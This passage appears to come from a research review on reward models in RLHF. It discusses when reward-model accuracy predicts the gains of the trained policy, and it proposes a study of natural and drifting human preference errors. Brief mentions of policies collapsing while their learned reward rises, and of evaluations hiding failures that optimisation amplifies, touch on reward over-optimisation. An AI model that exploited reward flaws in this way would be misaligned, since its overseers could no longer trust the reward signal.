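Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer another explanation, which is that some ranking errors do no harm. Their theory covers policy gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO. In its simplest version, training raises a response's score inside the policy at a rate of

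(probability of the response) × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

Suppose an excellent response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is then −0.44. Each response's rate is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which gives 0.014 for the excellent response and 0.37 for the mediocre one. The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre response first and can stay there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the rates become 0.020 and −0.006, and the policy moves towards the excellent response. This error makes the reward model less accurate but speeds up learning.

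They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the true reward. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A modified measure, which ignores mistakes about responses that score below the policy's average, usually predicted the gain better but still weakly. Each correlation is imprecise because it is based on only 13 reward models, so a measured value of 0.4 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.8. The trends were similar with a different true reward, with a GPT model as judge and with accuracy measured on RewardBench 2, which makes the general conclusion more credible.

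A reward model's benchmark score can be a poor guide to how well a policy trained with it will perform. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models with similar benchmark scores. The policy trained with one kept improving, while the policy trained with the other collapsed even though its learned reward rose steadily. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between its scores and results after PPO, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two other personalised benchmarks.

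The result of a comparison can also depend on when training stops. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy that used a specially trained judge as its reward model reached a rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460. A policy that used the same judge model without the special training had a lower peak but was rated 542 at step 460.

In robotics, by contrast, *RoboReward* (2026) found a strong link between a reward model's accuracy on held-out episodes and the agent's later performance in simulated tasks. The simulator supplied exact rewards, and accuracy meant closeness to those rewards rather than correct ranking. But *CriticHack* (2026) found that the evaluation of a visual reward model for robots can hide failures on the behaviour that optimisation makes more common. Accuracy seems to predict the agent's performance well when the test cases resemble what the trained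 policy will do.

### A test with natural errors, dated labels and a trained policy

A convincing test of methods for learning from noisy and changing preferences would use actual human errors, dated labels, and a policy trained on the learned reward.

1. Collect preference labels from the same people over at least six months. Record who gave each label, when, and under which instructions.
2. Repeat a fixed set of pairs every month to measure inconsistency and drift. Have experts check a random sample to estimate how many labels are wrong.
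3. Train policies on the labels from all but the last month, using ordinary training, a loss corrected for flips, age weighting, a pessimistic method and combinations of these. Choose every setting, including the KL coefficient β, without using labels from the last month.
4. Sample responses at several points in training. Ask the original annotators to compare them in the last month, and ask experts to judge a subset.
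5. Repeat the training with the dates shuffled, and again with random flips added to expert-checked labels at the measured error rate.

If age weighting helps because preferences changed, shuffling the dates should remove its benefit. Randomly flipping preference labels would show whether the usual tests with artificial errors predict how methods rank on natural errors. Each comparison of two policies would need about 800 judgements to reliably detect a true win rate of 55%, and about 4,900 to detect one of 52%.

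Four existing studies each cover part of this test, but none trained a policy on human labels and used their dates to track real changes in preference. Cheng and colleagues trained a backflip policy on labels with natural errors, but they had only 100 labels and did not measure drift. Cao and colleagues trained language models on MultiPref's human labels without using the dates, and an AI model judged the results. Son and colleagues trained policies on dated labels but simulated the drift. Chen and colleagues had dated human votes but did not train a policy.
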